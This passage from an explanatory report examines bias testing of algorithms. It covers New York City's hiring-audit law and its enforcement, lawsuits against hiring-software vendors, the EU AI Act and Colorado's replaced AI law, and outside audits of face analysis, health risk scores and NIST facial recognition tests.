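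Even an audit of each position can be too narrow if it looks only at the software. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed job seekers through Barcelona's public employment agency, which New York's law does not cover. Women were 51.5 percent of those registered and 49.8 percent of those hired, not a statistically significant difference. But examining the whole process revealed five disparities, which arose from a combination of the available vacancies, the keywords staff chose, the platform's filters, manual shortlisting and employers' choices. Several of these steps involve people, so a better test of the algorithm alone would not have found every gap.

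### Why an employer's silence proves nothing

Few employers published audit reports or notices. In late 2023 Wright and colleagues trained 155 students at Cornell University to search for them as a job seeker would. The students checked the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After verifying the students' findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

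| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

These results don't show that 95 percent of the employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may use them but give their output too little weight for the law to apply. Two companies using identical software could have different duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. An employer might also be waiting for an auditor, have hidden the report deep in its website, or have decided to keep a bad result private. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but can't calculate how many don't comply.

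The sample was also limited largely to employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice sent by email. But the employers' replies suggest that the definition matters a great deal. Of the 26 that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that it did not believe the law covered its tool.

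The published reports were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. The tools may treat groups fairly evenly, but the researchers suspected that employers were withholding bad results. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then not published it. One employer had posted ratios below 0.8 but removed the report before the students began their search. It did not answer when the researchers asked about this, and it may have stopped using the tool.

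Withholding a bad result can be rational for an employer, because publishing it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination, and a federal lawsuit could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues suggest covering every system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Whittaker made a similar argument on the city's task force, that a system's purpose should decide whether it counts. Wright and colleagues also want a central collection of audits, and they raise the idea of a safe harbour, which would protect employers from liability for what they disclose.

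### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, one for each combination of tool and position. The reports covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500.

In this larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, because that figure counts ratios rather than audits. The 386 ratios came from 13 distinct reports, or about 30 per report, so the nine low ones could have been spread across most of the reports. With so many groups in each audit, a small group's ratio can also fall below 0.8 by chance. All the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

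A bigger problem is that 83 percent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several cases most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown sex or race, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

s/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x)/(n + x)

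Both limits assume that everyone in the unknown category belongs to the group. The lower limit assumes they were all rejected, and the upper limit assumes they were all selected. In the earlier example, the tool selected 200 of 800 women. If the sex of another 100 applicants is unknown, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 200/900 (0.22) to 300/900 (0.33). With the men's rate held at 0.30, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.74 or as high as 1.11, so an audit that reports 0.83 would not show whether the tool is above or below the threshold.

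Under this extreme assumption, 70 percent of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The figure fell to 28 percent when the researchers assumed that applicants whose race or sex was unknown had the same mix of groups as the rest. DCWP prohibits employers from guessing people's race or sex to fill these gaps, which prevents errors from wrong guesses but leaves the data incomplete. It lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, and most of the ratios missing for this reason in the Cornell study were for Indigenous groups.

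If an employer has too little data of its own, the auditor can use test data, but DCWP has set no standards for test data. About 16 percent of the reports relied on it. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator, and random scores will show little difference between groups whatever the real tool does.

Auditors' limited access is part of the explanation. Employers and their auditors normally can't see the vendor's training data or the inner workings of its model, and Local Law 144 gives auditors no right to see them. Auditors told researchers that they struggled to get even the data they needed for the required calculations. Gerchick and colleagues propose that vendors let auditors run any test they like on a system through a secure connection. Vendors could keep their trade secrets because they wouldn't have to hand over the model.

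### How the city enforced the law

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. In June 2025 Vilda Vera Mayuga, then its commissioner, told the City Council that the department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. She said it took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

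The state comptroller's office explained part of the shortage in a December 2025 audit of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. Its staff called the city's 311 hotline to report problems with hiring tools, and 75 percent of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Before calling, an applicant would have to suspect a violation, which is hard when the employer has published nothing.

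DCWP had also reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as audit quality, auditor independence and how the companies posted the results. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, which researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made. The review therefore covered only companies that had made some effort to comply.

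DCWP accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full. It agreed to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and examine audits more closely. But it declined to look for violations without a complaint or to fully investigate those the comptroller had found. It also said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance, which means little because it had hardly looked. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, though they work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and would benefit from it.

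Soon afterwards the department got a new commissioner under Mayor Mamdani, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. He has gained a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. In February 2026 the department inspected employment agencies and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them in a campaign against the exploitation of job seekers (DCWP, 2026). That campaign was not about algorithms, but it shows that the department can check a whole industry without waiting for complaints. Local Law 144 also applies to employment agencies, and the Cornell study had found no audits from them.

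WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's November warning to clients, lists algorithmic decision-making among Levine's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. But his best-known initiatives have concerned prices, fees and subscriptions. The department does not appear to have announced a fine or lawsuit under Local Law 144 in 2026, although it may have sent warnings without publicizing them.

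### What the law changed

Local Law 144 has created a small market for audits. Gerchick and colleagues identified 11 auditing firms, and three of them produced more than half the reports. The law has also made public some data that companies would otherwise have kept private. The researchers used this data to build an open dataset and show how much information the audits lack.

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers had stopped using such tools even though nobody was enforcing the law. One company told Wright and colleagues that it avoided using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but used them elsewhere. This is better evidence that a rule affected behavior than exists for most of the rules on government algorithms, because the company gave the law as its reason.

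No one knows whether applicants benefited. An employer that stops using a biased tool usually returns to human screening, where the law does not require anyone to measure bias.

The audits can't show a trend. Of 25 reports from 2023, Gerchick and colleagues could match only 13 with a report for 2024. Some of the 2024 reports seemed to reuse data from the same period as the 2023 ones, and some employers had replaced the first report with the second at the same web address. Most reports did not identify the version of the tool, so a better impact ratio could come from a fairer model, a different group of applicants or a change in the missing data. A real comparison would also need selection rates from before the law took effect, including for positions where people did the screening.

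### Lawsuits over hiring software

Unlike Local Law 144, existing laws against discrimination make some results illegal. In 2023 iTutorGroup agreed to pay $365,000 to settle an EEOC lawsuit over a system that automatically rejected older applicants. New York's audits would not have detected this because they don't measure age bias.

In a much larger case, *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, a Black job seeker, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its products. He alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. According to Dunham, the court has ruled that Workday can be treated as an employer under federal law because it does screening that its customers would otherwise do themselves. The lawsuit can therefore proceed against the vendor, which New York City's law does not regulate.

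In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026).

Workday is now trying to break up the group. In filings on 10 November 2026, it called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday said that two different companies had built the three disputed features, that each customer decides whether and how to use them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. If customers configure the software differently, that is also a reason to distrust an audit that combines their data. A notice naming the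 tool would help applicants who can't show that the software scored them, but Local Law 144 requires only a general notice.

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over evidence that auditors never see, but it is slow. The hearing on Workday's motion is set for 9 March 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), and the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Another suit, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, concerns whether companies that score applicants have the same disclosure duties as credit reporting agencies. If they do, applicants might learn about scores they now never see.

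Federal support for such cases has weakened. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports that a June 2026 government memo argued against enforcing the law where practices have unequal effects but no discriminatory intent. The memo said such enforcement conflicts with Title VII, the main federal statute on job discrimination. New York's law depends partly on employers' fear that a low impact ratio will prompt a federal investigation. With less to fear, employers have less reason to replace a biased tool, though also less reason to hide its audit. Job seekers can still sue on their own, as Mobley did.

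## General duties to test for discrimination: the EU AI Act and Colorado

New York's hiring law covers one use of software in one city. In 2017 AI Now had recommended a broader rule, that companies test any AI system for bias before releasing it. Lawmakers in Congress, the European Union and Colorado have since drafted general legislation along these lines, covering fields such as employment, credit and education. Congress has never voted on its bill. The European Union passed its law but postponed the main duties until December 2027, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

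### A federal bill without a vote

The Algorithmic Accountability Act would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to require impact assessments from large companies. The bill was first introduced in 2019, and its sponsors, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Yvette Clarke, reintroduced it in 2022, 2023 and 2025. EPIC (2025), a privacy group, has supported it since 2019.

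The latest version of the bill would apply to companies with more than $50 million in annual receipts, among others, according to *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* by the bill tracker PolicyRisk. They would have to record their data sources and testing methods, any differences in performance between groups, and what they did about those differences. The FTC would receive a summary, and a public repository would hold information from the reports. AI Now wanted companies to publish the actual methods and results, so the bill only partly meets that demand.

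The Senate version went to committee in June 2025. The House version followed in September with 31 sponsors, all Democrats, and was still in committee when LegiScan last updated its *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025). Republicans control both chambers, and most Senate bills need 60 of 100 votes, so a bill with support from one party has little chance. But Democrats didn't bring it to a vote in 2022 either, when they held both chambers. Committees rarely explain why they don't act on a bill, so it is hard to say how much of the failure was due to business opposition rather than other priorities. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027.

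### What the EU requires before sale

The EU AI Act of 2024 puts most of its testing duties on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants, scoring borrowers, grading students and deciding on public benefits, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires a provider to do five things:

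1. **Manage risks (Article 9).** The provider identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduces them to an acceptable level. It must test the system before sale, against measures and thresholds it has set in advance.
2. **Examine the data (Article 10).** The provider checks training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and takes steps to correct them. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on.
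3. **Achieve suitable accuracy (Article 15).** The provider states the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
4. **Assess conformity (Article 43).** The provider confirms that the system meets the requirements, signs a declaration and registers the system in an EU database.
5. **Monitor after sale (Article 72).** The provider collects and analyses data on how the system performs throughout its life.

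For most stand-alone systems, including hiring and credit software, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and products that already need outside assessment under safety law. Regulators can inspect the provider's file later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover. They have much more power than New York's consumer department, but nobody outside the company has to read the test results before the system goes on sale.

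The Act doesn't set a maximum error rate or a minimum impact ratio. Suppose a credit-scoring system is right about 92 percent of applicants in a majority group and 72 percent in a minority group that makes up a tenth of applicants. Its overall accuracy is 90 percent, and the provider could declare that figure. The instructions must give accuracy for specific groups only "when appropriate", which could allow the provider to omit the 72 percent figure. The provider would still have to look for bias, and a regulator could ask what it found.

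Testing for bias requires data on race, health or other sensitive characteristics, which European privacy law restricts. The 2024 text allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the EU has now extended the legal basis for this processing. Without such data, providers would face the same data gaps as New York's hiring auditors.

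A provider can also avoid the duties by documenting that its system does only a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence decisions. This exception resembles the "principal basis" test that US agencies use, but unlike that test, it never applies to a system on the high-risk list that profiles individuals. A company therefore could not exempt a tool like COMPAS by calling its scores advisory.

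### How much the public would see

The EU's duties match AI Now's recommendations closely on testing and much less closely on publication:

| AI Now's request in 2017 | Nearest duty in the EU AI Act | Who can see the result |
|---|---|---|
| Test for bias and error before release | Test before sale; examine data for bias | Authorities, on request |
| Publish methods and assumptions | Record them in a technical file | Authorities, on request |
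| Publish results | State accuracy in the instructions for use | Customers, and usually the public through the EU database |
| Label versions clearly | Record the version in the technical file | Authorities, on request |
| Monitor use across communities, and answer to the public | Analyse performance; report serious incidents | Authorities, for incidents |

Providers must upload their instructions for use to the database, which would make some test results public. Systems for policing, migration and border control are exempt, although the AI Now Institute had named criminal justice first among the high-stakes fields where it wanted public scrutiny. The institute also wanted open, academically rigorous processes to decide how companies monitor their systems, and wanted those processes to prioritise the experiences of marginalised communities. Under the Act, each provider writes its own monitoring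 plan.

Article 27 also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and those that use AI to score borrowers or price life and health insurance. Before first use, they must describe how and how often they will use the system, who it could affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then notify the regulator of the results. Public authorities must usually put a summary in the EU database.

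An ordinary private employer doesn't have to carry out the Article 27 impact assessment, although the Act classifies hiring software as high-risk. Article 27 also doesn't give the public the comment period or the right of challenge that Reisman and colleagues proposed. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the assessment doesn't produce a score that triggers further duties.

### The EU's new timetable

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

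The delay was partly because companies lacked technical standards that turn the Act's general wording into specific procedures, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, so the committees that write the standards will decide much of what "sufficiently representative" data means. The European standards bodies were originally supposed to finish by April 2025. The duties will now apply on fixed dates, even if the standards are late again.

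The EU AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties take effect, until the provider significantly changes their design. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to avoid major changes afterwards, including changes that might make a system fairer.

The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope and allowed the European Commission to limit the Act's application where other product laws contain similar AI requirements (SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). This could spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork without weakening protection, provided the other laws require equivalent tests.

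### Colorado's 2024 law and its replacement

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI in May 2024. It would have required developers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Developers would have had to tell their customers how they had evaluated a system for performance and discrimination before selling it. This requirement resembled AI Now's pre-release trial, except that the information would have gone to customers and, on request, the attorney general.

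Governor Jared Polis signed the law despite "reservations", as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recalls. Attempts to amend it in 2025 failed, and the legislature postponed it from February to 30 June 2026. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the new date, Polis signed a replacement. The main differences are these:

| | 2024 law | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
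| Reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Required | Dropped |
| Account of testing before sale | Developer gives it to customers | Dropped; developer discloses known risks and limitations |
| Risk management programme | Required of deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Required of deployers at least once a year | Dropped |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| Explanation, data correction and human review after an adverse decision | Required | Required, with exceptions |
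| Start date | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

The replacement therefore mainly covers notice and appeal. A developer must disclose the risks it knows about but doesn't have to look for others, so a developer that never tests for bias may have less to disclose than one that does.

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, is in some ways stronger than comparable rules elsewhere. It covers a tool if the output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. An employer therefore can't avoid the law, as it can in New York, by giving the software no more weight than some other factor. When a person reviews a decision, the law requires that reviewer to have training and the authority to change it, to consider the underlying evidence and not to default to the software's output. But deployers have to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

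Another provision of the new law could affect cases like the one against Workday. In lawsuits under Colorado's discrimination laws, it divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. It also generally voids contract clauses that make one pay for the other's discrimination, including clauses in a vendor's standard contract that shift its liability to customers. The new law creates no right to sue, so the provision helps only people who can bring a case under the older laws.

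Colorado's law exempts spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. New York's task force had debated whether to cover such spreadsheets. Colorado also exempts general chatbots if nobody markets or configures them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. AI Now had suggested a similar restriction in 2017, that companies could license general-purpose models only for approved uses. Colorado requires a written policy, but a company can qualify for the exemption without checking whether users follow it.

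### Arguments over the repeal

Supporters of the 2024 law thought people needed protection before a decision harmed them, because a rejected tenant or job applicant seldom has the evidence to prove discrimination. Opponents said the law would be expensive and drive business away. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry expected companies to avoid Colorado because of it. Nobody could test this prediction, since the law never took effect.

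Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) says that concern about overregulation led the state to form a bipartisan legislative committee, which recommended the changes. It cites the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the EU's agreement to delay its Act as signs of that concern. The EU agreed to the delay in the same month that Polis signed the replacement, probably too late to have prompted the committee, although the delay had been proposed the previous autumn.

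The federal campaign had more direct effects. Congress had not agreed to override state AI laws, so in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court (Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, arguing among other things that the 2024 law violated its freedom of speech. The federal government joined the case two weeks later.

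The government challenged the idea behind bias testing. It argued, as quoted in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, that an AI system's results will inevitably differ between groups, that companies fearing liability will adjust their systems to remove the differences, and that the law therefore pushes them to treat people according to race and sex. It also objected that the law exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

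Measuring a gap treats nobody differently, but a company's response to it might. Adding points to one group's scores would raise the constitutional problem that the government describes, whereas correcting faulty records or dropping an irrelevant question changes the system for everyone. The 2024 law also defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* differential treatment or impact, so its supporters could argue that it only required care to avoid what other laws already prohibited. The government had already argued that companies would have to act before any court had found their results unlawful. No court has decided between these views, and the law's replacement drops the disputed duty.

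The lawsuit still affects the replacement law. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved an agreement that stops Weiser from investigating or penalising violations of the 2024 law, or of any law that replaced it in that session. The agreement covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order's wording isn't limited to one company, although Jenner & Block describes the agreement as protecting xAI. Read literally, the order also bars Weiser from ever acting on violations from that period, even if Colorado wins. The docket showed no injunction request by mid-November, because xAI doesn't have to file one until the state has adopted final rules.

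### What can be judged so far

Colorado was still taking comments on draft rules on 26 October. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* says the law will start on time only if the rules are finished, but the signed text sets the date without that condition. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. They apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, and they generally require companies to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) says this requirement doesn't apply to certain hiring and admissions tools if they work without unlawfully discriminating. An employer that relies on the exception therefore has a reason to test its software, even though Colorado no longer requires a developer to describe such tests.

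None of the general duties to test for discrimination has ever been in force. By the four levels used for the other recommendations, the EU's duties have been adopted but not carried out, and Colorado's testing duties were adopted and then withdrawn. Some companies probably improved their systems while preparing for the original deadlines, but no compliance figures show how many. Companies that prepared early gained no legal advantage over those that waited.

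There is equally little evidence on cost. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it forecast that complying with that early draft would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, or roughly 4 percent of the system's value. In Colorado, the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no estimate of what the new rules would cost businesses, and asked for at least another 12 months before companies have to comply (Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). A better estimate would help, but repeated postponement prevents anyone from measuring the real costs, so each new debate about delay has to rely on the same predictions.

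Colorado has budgeted $46,190 for its own work under the law in the first year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time employee. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies usually get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a lawsuit. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how many companies missed the deadline to correct a violation. The report doesn't have to cover how many people asked for a human review or how often the reviewer changed the decision.

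## Outside audits of commercial systems, and the bans on facial recognition

While lawmakers drafted and postponed requirements to test for discrimination, outside researchers tested commercial products on their own initiative. Their best-known audits, of face analysis software and a health risk score, include the same measurement before and after a correction, which New York's hiring audits lack. Facial recognition also prompted some of the firmest restrictions of the period. Several cities banned their police from using it, and some large companies stopped selling it to police.

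### How Gender Shades tested three companies

In 2017 Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ all sold software that labels a face in a photo as male or female. None of the three reported how its software performed on the standard tests. Those tests would have shown little about how well the software worked on darker-skinned women, who made up 4.4 percent of the people in IJB-A, a test set released by the US government.

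Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, built a more balanced test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), all with many women in parliament. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, and the researchers counted the first three points as lighter and the last three as darker. Each combination of sex and skin type made up between 21 and 30 percent of the set. The researchers then counted how often each company's software chose the wrong sex:

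| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Microsoft could truthfully have advertised an accuracy of 94 percent on this test, although its software got one in five darker-skinned women wrong.

Image quality can't fully account for the gap. The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were consistent and showed people of both skin types. Among these portraits, Microsoft's software misclassified 24 percent of darker-skinned women and nobody else. Skin colour may not be the whole cause either, because it may correlate with face shapes or styles of appearance that were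 rare in the training data, which the companies did not describe.

### How the companies' errors changed

The researchers sent the companies their results in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. That August, Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, ran the same portraits through the companies' updated software. They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out:

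| | Darker women, May 2017 | Darker women, August 2018 | Lighter men, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | 0.0% |

The audit probably caused much of this improvement. All three companies it named released new versions within seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades in their announcements. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still misclassified darker-skinned women about as often as the three named companies had a year earlier.

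Nobody had run this test on Amazon and Kairos in 2017, though, so they may also have improved, from a worse starting point. Quartz reported that IBM said it had already been working on the problem for nine months, which would mean it began well before it saw the results.

In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues tested Microsoft, Amazon and a company called Clarifai on 1,600 photos of 80 celebrities (*Saving Face*, 2020). Amazon, which *Actionable Auditing* had already named, labelled sex almost as accurately for the worst-served group as for the best-served, with a difference of only half a percentage point. At Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered, the difference was 19.1 points. Amazon's figures for 2018 and 2019 aren't directly comparable, because the earlier audit used parliamentary portraits. But in two separate rounds, companies improved after researchers named them, which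 makes coincidence less likely.

These researchers had advantages that the auditors of New York City's hiring tools lack. They chose which products to test, published the results whether or not the companies liked them, and compared competitors. Each company also controlled its software, so a single correction could reach many customers.

### Whether the companies tuned their products to the test

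A company can lower its measured error rate by preparing for a particular test without improving its product much. Raji and Buolamwini did not share the portraits between the two audits, but the first paper contained enough detail for a company to rebuild the set. IBM ran its own version of the test, counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident, and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women. The follow-up audit found a rate of 17 percent.

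Microsoft's software labelled 99.9 percent of the celebrity photos correctly although they were not in the original set, which is evidence that it was not simply tuned to the photos in that set. Famous faces may be an easy test, however, since developers often train on photos of public figures. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports that having the same people in training data and public tests can inflate the measured accuracy of facial recognition by an order of magnitude at strict settings.

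There is better evidence that the companies concentrated on the task the auditors had publicised. Raji and colleagues also asked the software to estimate each celebrity's age to within eight years. Microsoft's and Amazon's software were each about 29 points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for the group with the most accurate estimates.

Even on the original task, the improvement did not extend to everyone. Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, tested the software on profile photos of professional cricketers. They compared the results for players from Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and the West Indies with results on the older celebrity set:

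| | Correct for women cricketers | Correct for men cricketers | Gap, in points | Gap on the celebrity photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 88% | 99% | 11 | 0.1 |
| Amazon | 82% | 99% | 17 | 0.8 |
| Face++ | 61% | 100% | 39 | 0.9 |

The test included only 369 women from these places, and their photos may differ from the celebrities' in more than skin type. Still, a buyer in India who relied on the celebrity results would have badly misjudged all three products. The companies fixed a real fault, but the fix was narrower than the 2018 figures suggest.

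### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

The second audit with a measured correction examined software that American health systems use to find patients who need extra help with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared patients' risk scores with signs of how ill they were, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

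The fault arose because the software's designers used future health care costs as a stand-in for illness. Black patients have less access to care, so the health system spends less on them than on other patients who are equally ill, and the software rated them as less needy. It could have predicted costs accurately for both groups and still been unfair. New York's child-welfare tool has a similar weakness because it predicts substantiated allegations rather than abuse itself.

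Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those who get extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They took their findings to the software's developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients at equal risk scores. When the researchers and the developer changed the software to predict a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* cites this as an 84 percent reduction in bias.

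This is strong evidence that the correction works on patient records, but it doesn't show how many health systems adopted it or whether Black patients then received more help or became healthier. The audit would be hard to repeat elsewhere because it required both the scores and the medical records, whereas testing the face software required only a set of photos and an ordinary customer's access.

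### What the government's facial recognition tests show

Facial recognition compares faces to establish who a person is, so software that guesses someone's sex is not facial recognition. It can compare one photo with another, as a passport gate does, or search a database for a match, as police do. In both cases the software calculates a similarity score and reports a match if the score is above a set threshold.

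In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers. It used 18.27 million photos from the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. When comparing two photos, many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia had no gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data affects the gap, although NIST did not investigate causes. The algorithms with the smallest gaps in database searches were also among the most accurate, so developers didn't have to give up accuracy for fairness.

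*Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, from the Federation of American Scientists, analyses NIST's results from March 2025, in which large gaps between groups remained. Among the ten best algorithms, false matches were on average 23 times as common for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe, and 4.6 times as common for women as for men. The best algorithm wrongly matched about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Ratios for such narrow groups are less reliable, and photos from different countries can differ in lighting and cameras. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the company sees a racial gap of only about 1.5 times in practice.

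The federation also tracked eight companies that had each submitted at least four versions to NIST. Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed their gaps by region, sex and age. SenseTime's gaps widened, and the other four companies had mixed results. Developers can evidently reduce the gaps, but publishing the figures has not made all of them do it.

A database search multiplies these errors. Suppose the software has a probability *f* of wrongly matching a person with any one similar-looking stranger, and the database contains *n* such strangers. If the comparisons are independent:

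chance of at least one false match = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The database that NIST uses for its search tests contains roughly 28,000 Eastern European women and 94,000 East Asian women. If *f* is one in a million for both groups, an Eastern European woman has a 2.8 percent chance of a false match and an East Asian woman has a 9 percent chance. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, false matches were about 200 times as common for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. By this formula, the make-up of the database would explain a difference of only about 3.4 times, and the algorithm would account for most of the rest. NIST also shows an algorithm with no gap larger than three times, so buyers can avoid the worst products.

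The same arithmetic applies to police mugshot databases. If police arrest members of one group more often, the databases contain more of that group's faces. Innocent members of the group are then falsely matched more often, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

### Why better software has not prevented wrongful arrests

Facial recognition has become much more accurate. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the error rate in NIST's test on matching high-quality photos fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. Grother, the NIST scientist who led the 2019 study, showed in *Face Recognition* (2026) that current algorithms could find his own 2004 portrait among those of 12 million other people, even from a photo in full profile. He also warned that a very low-resolution image can produce a high match score against the wrong person's photo.

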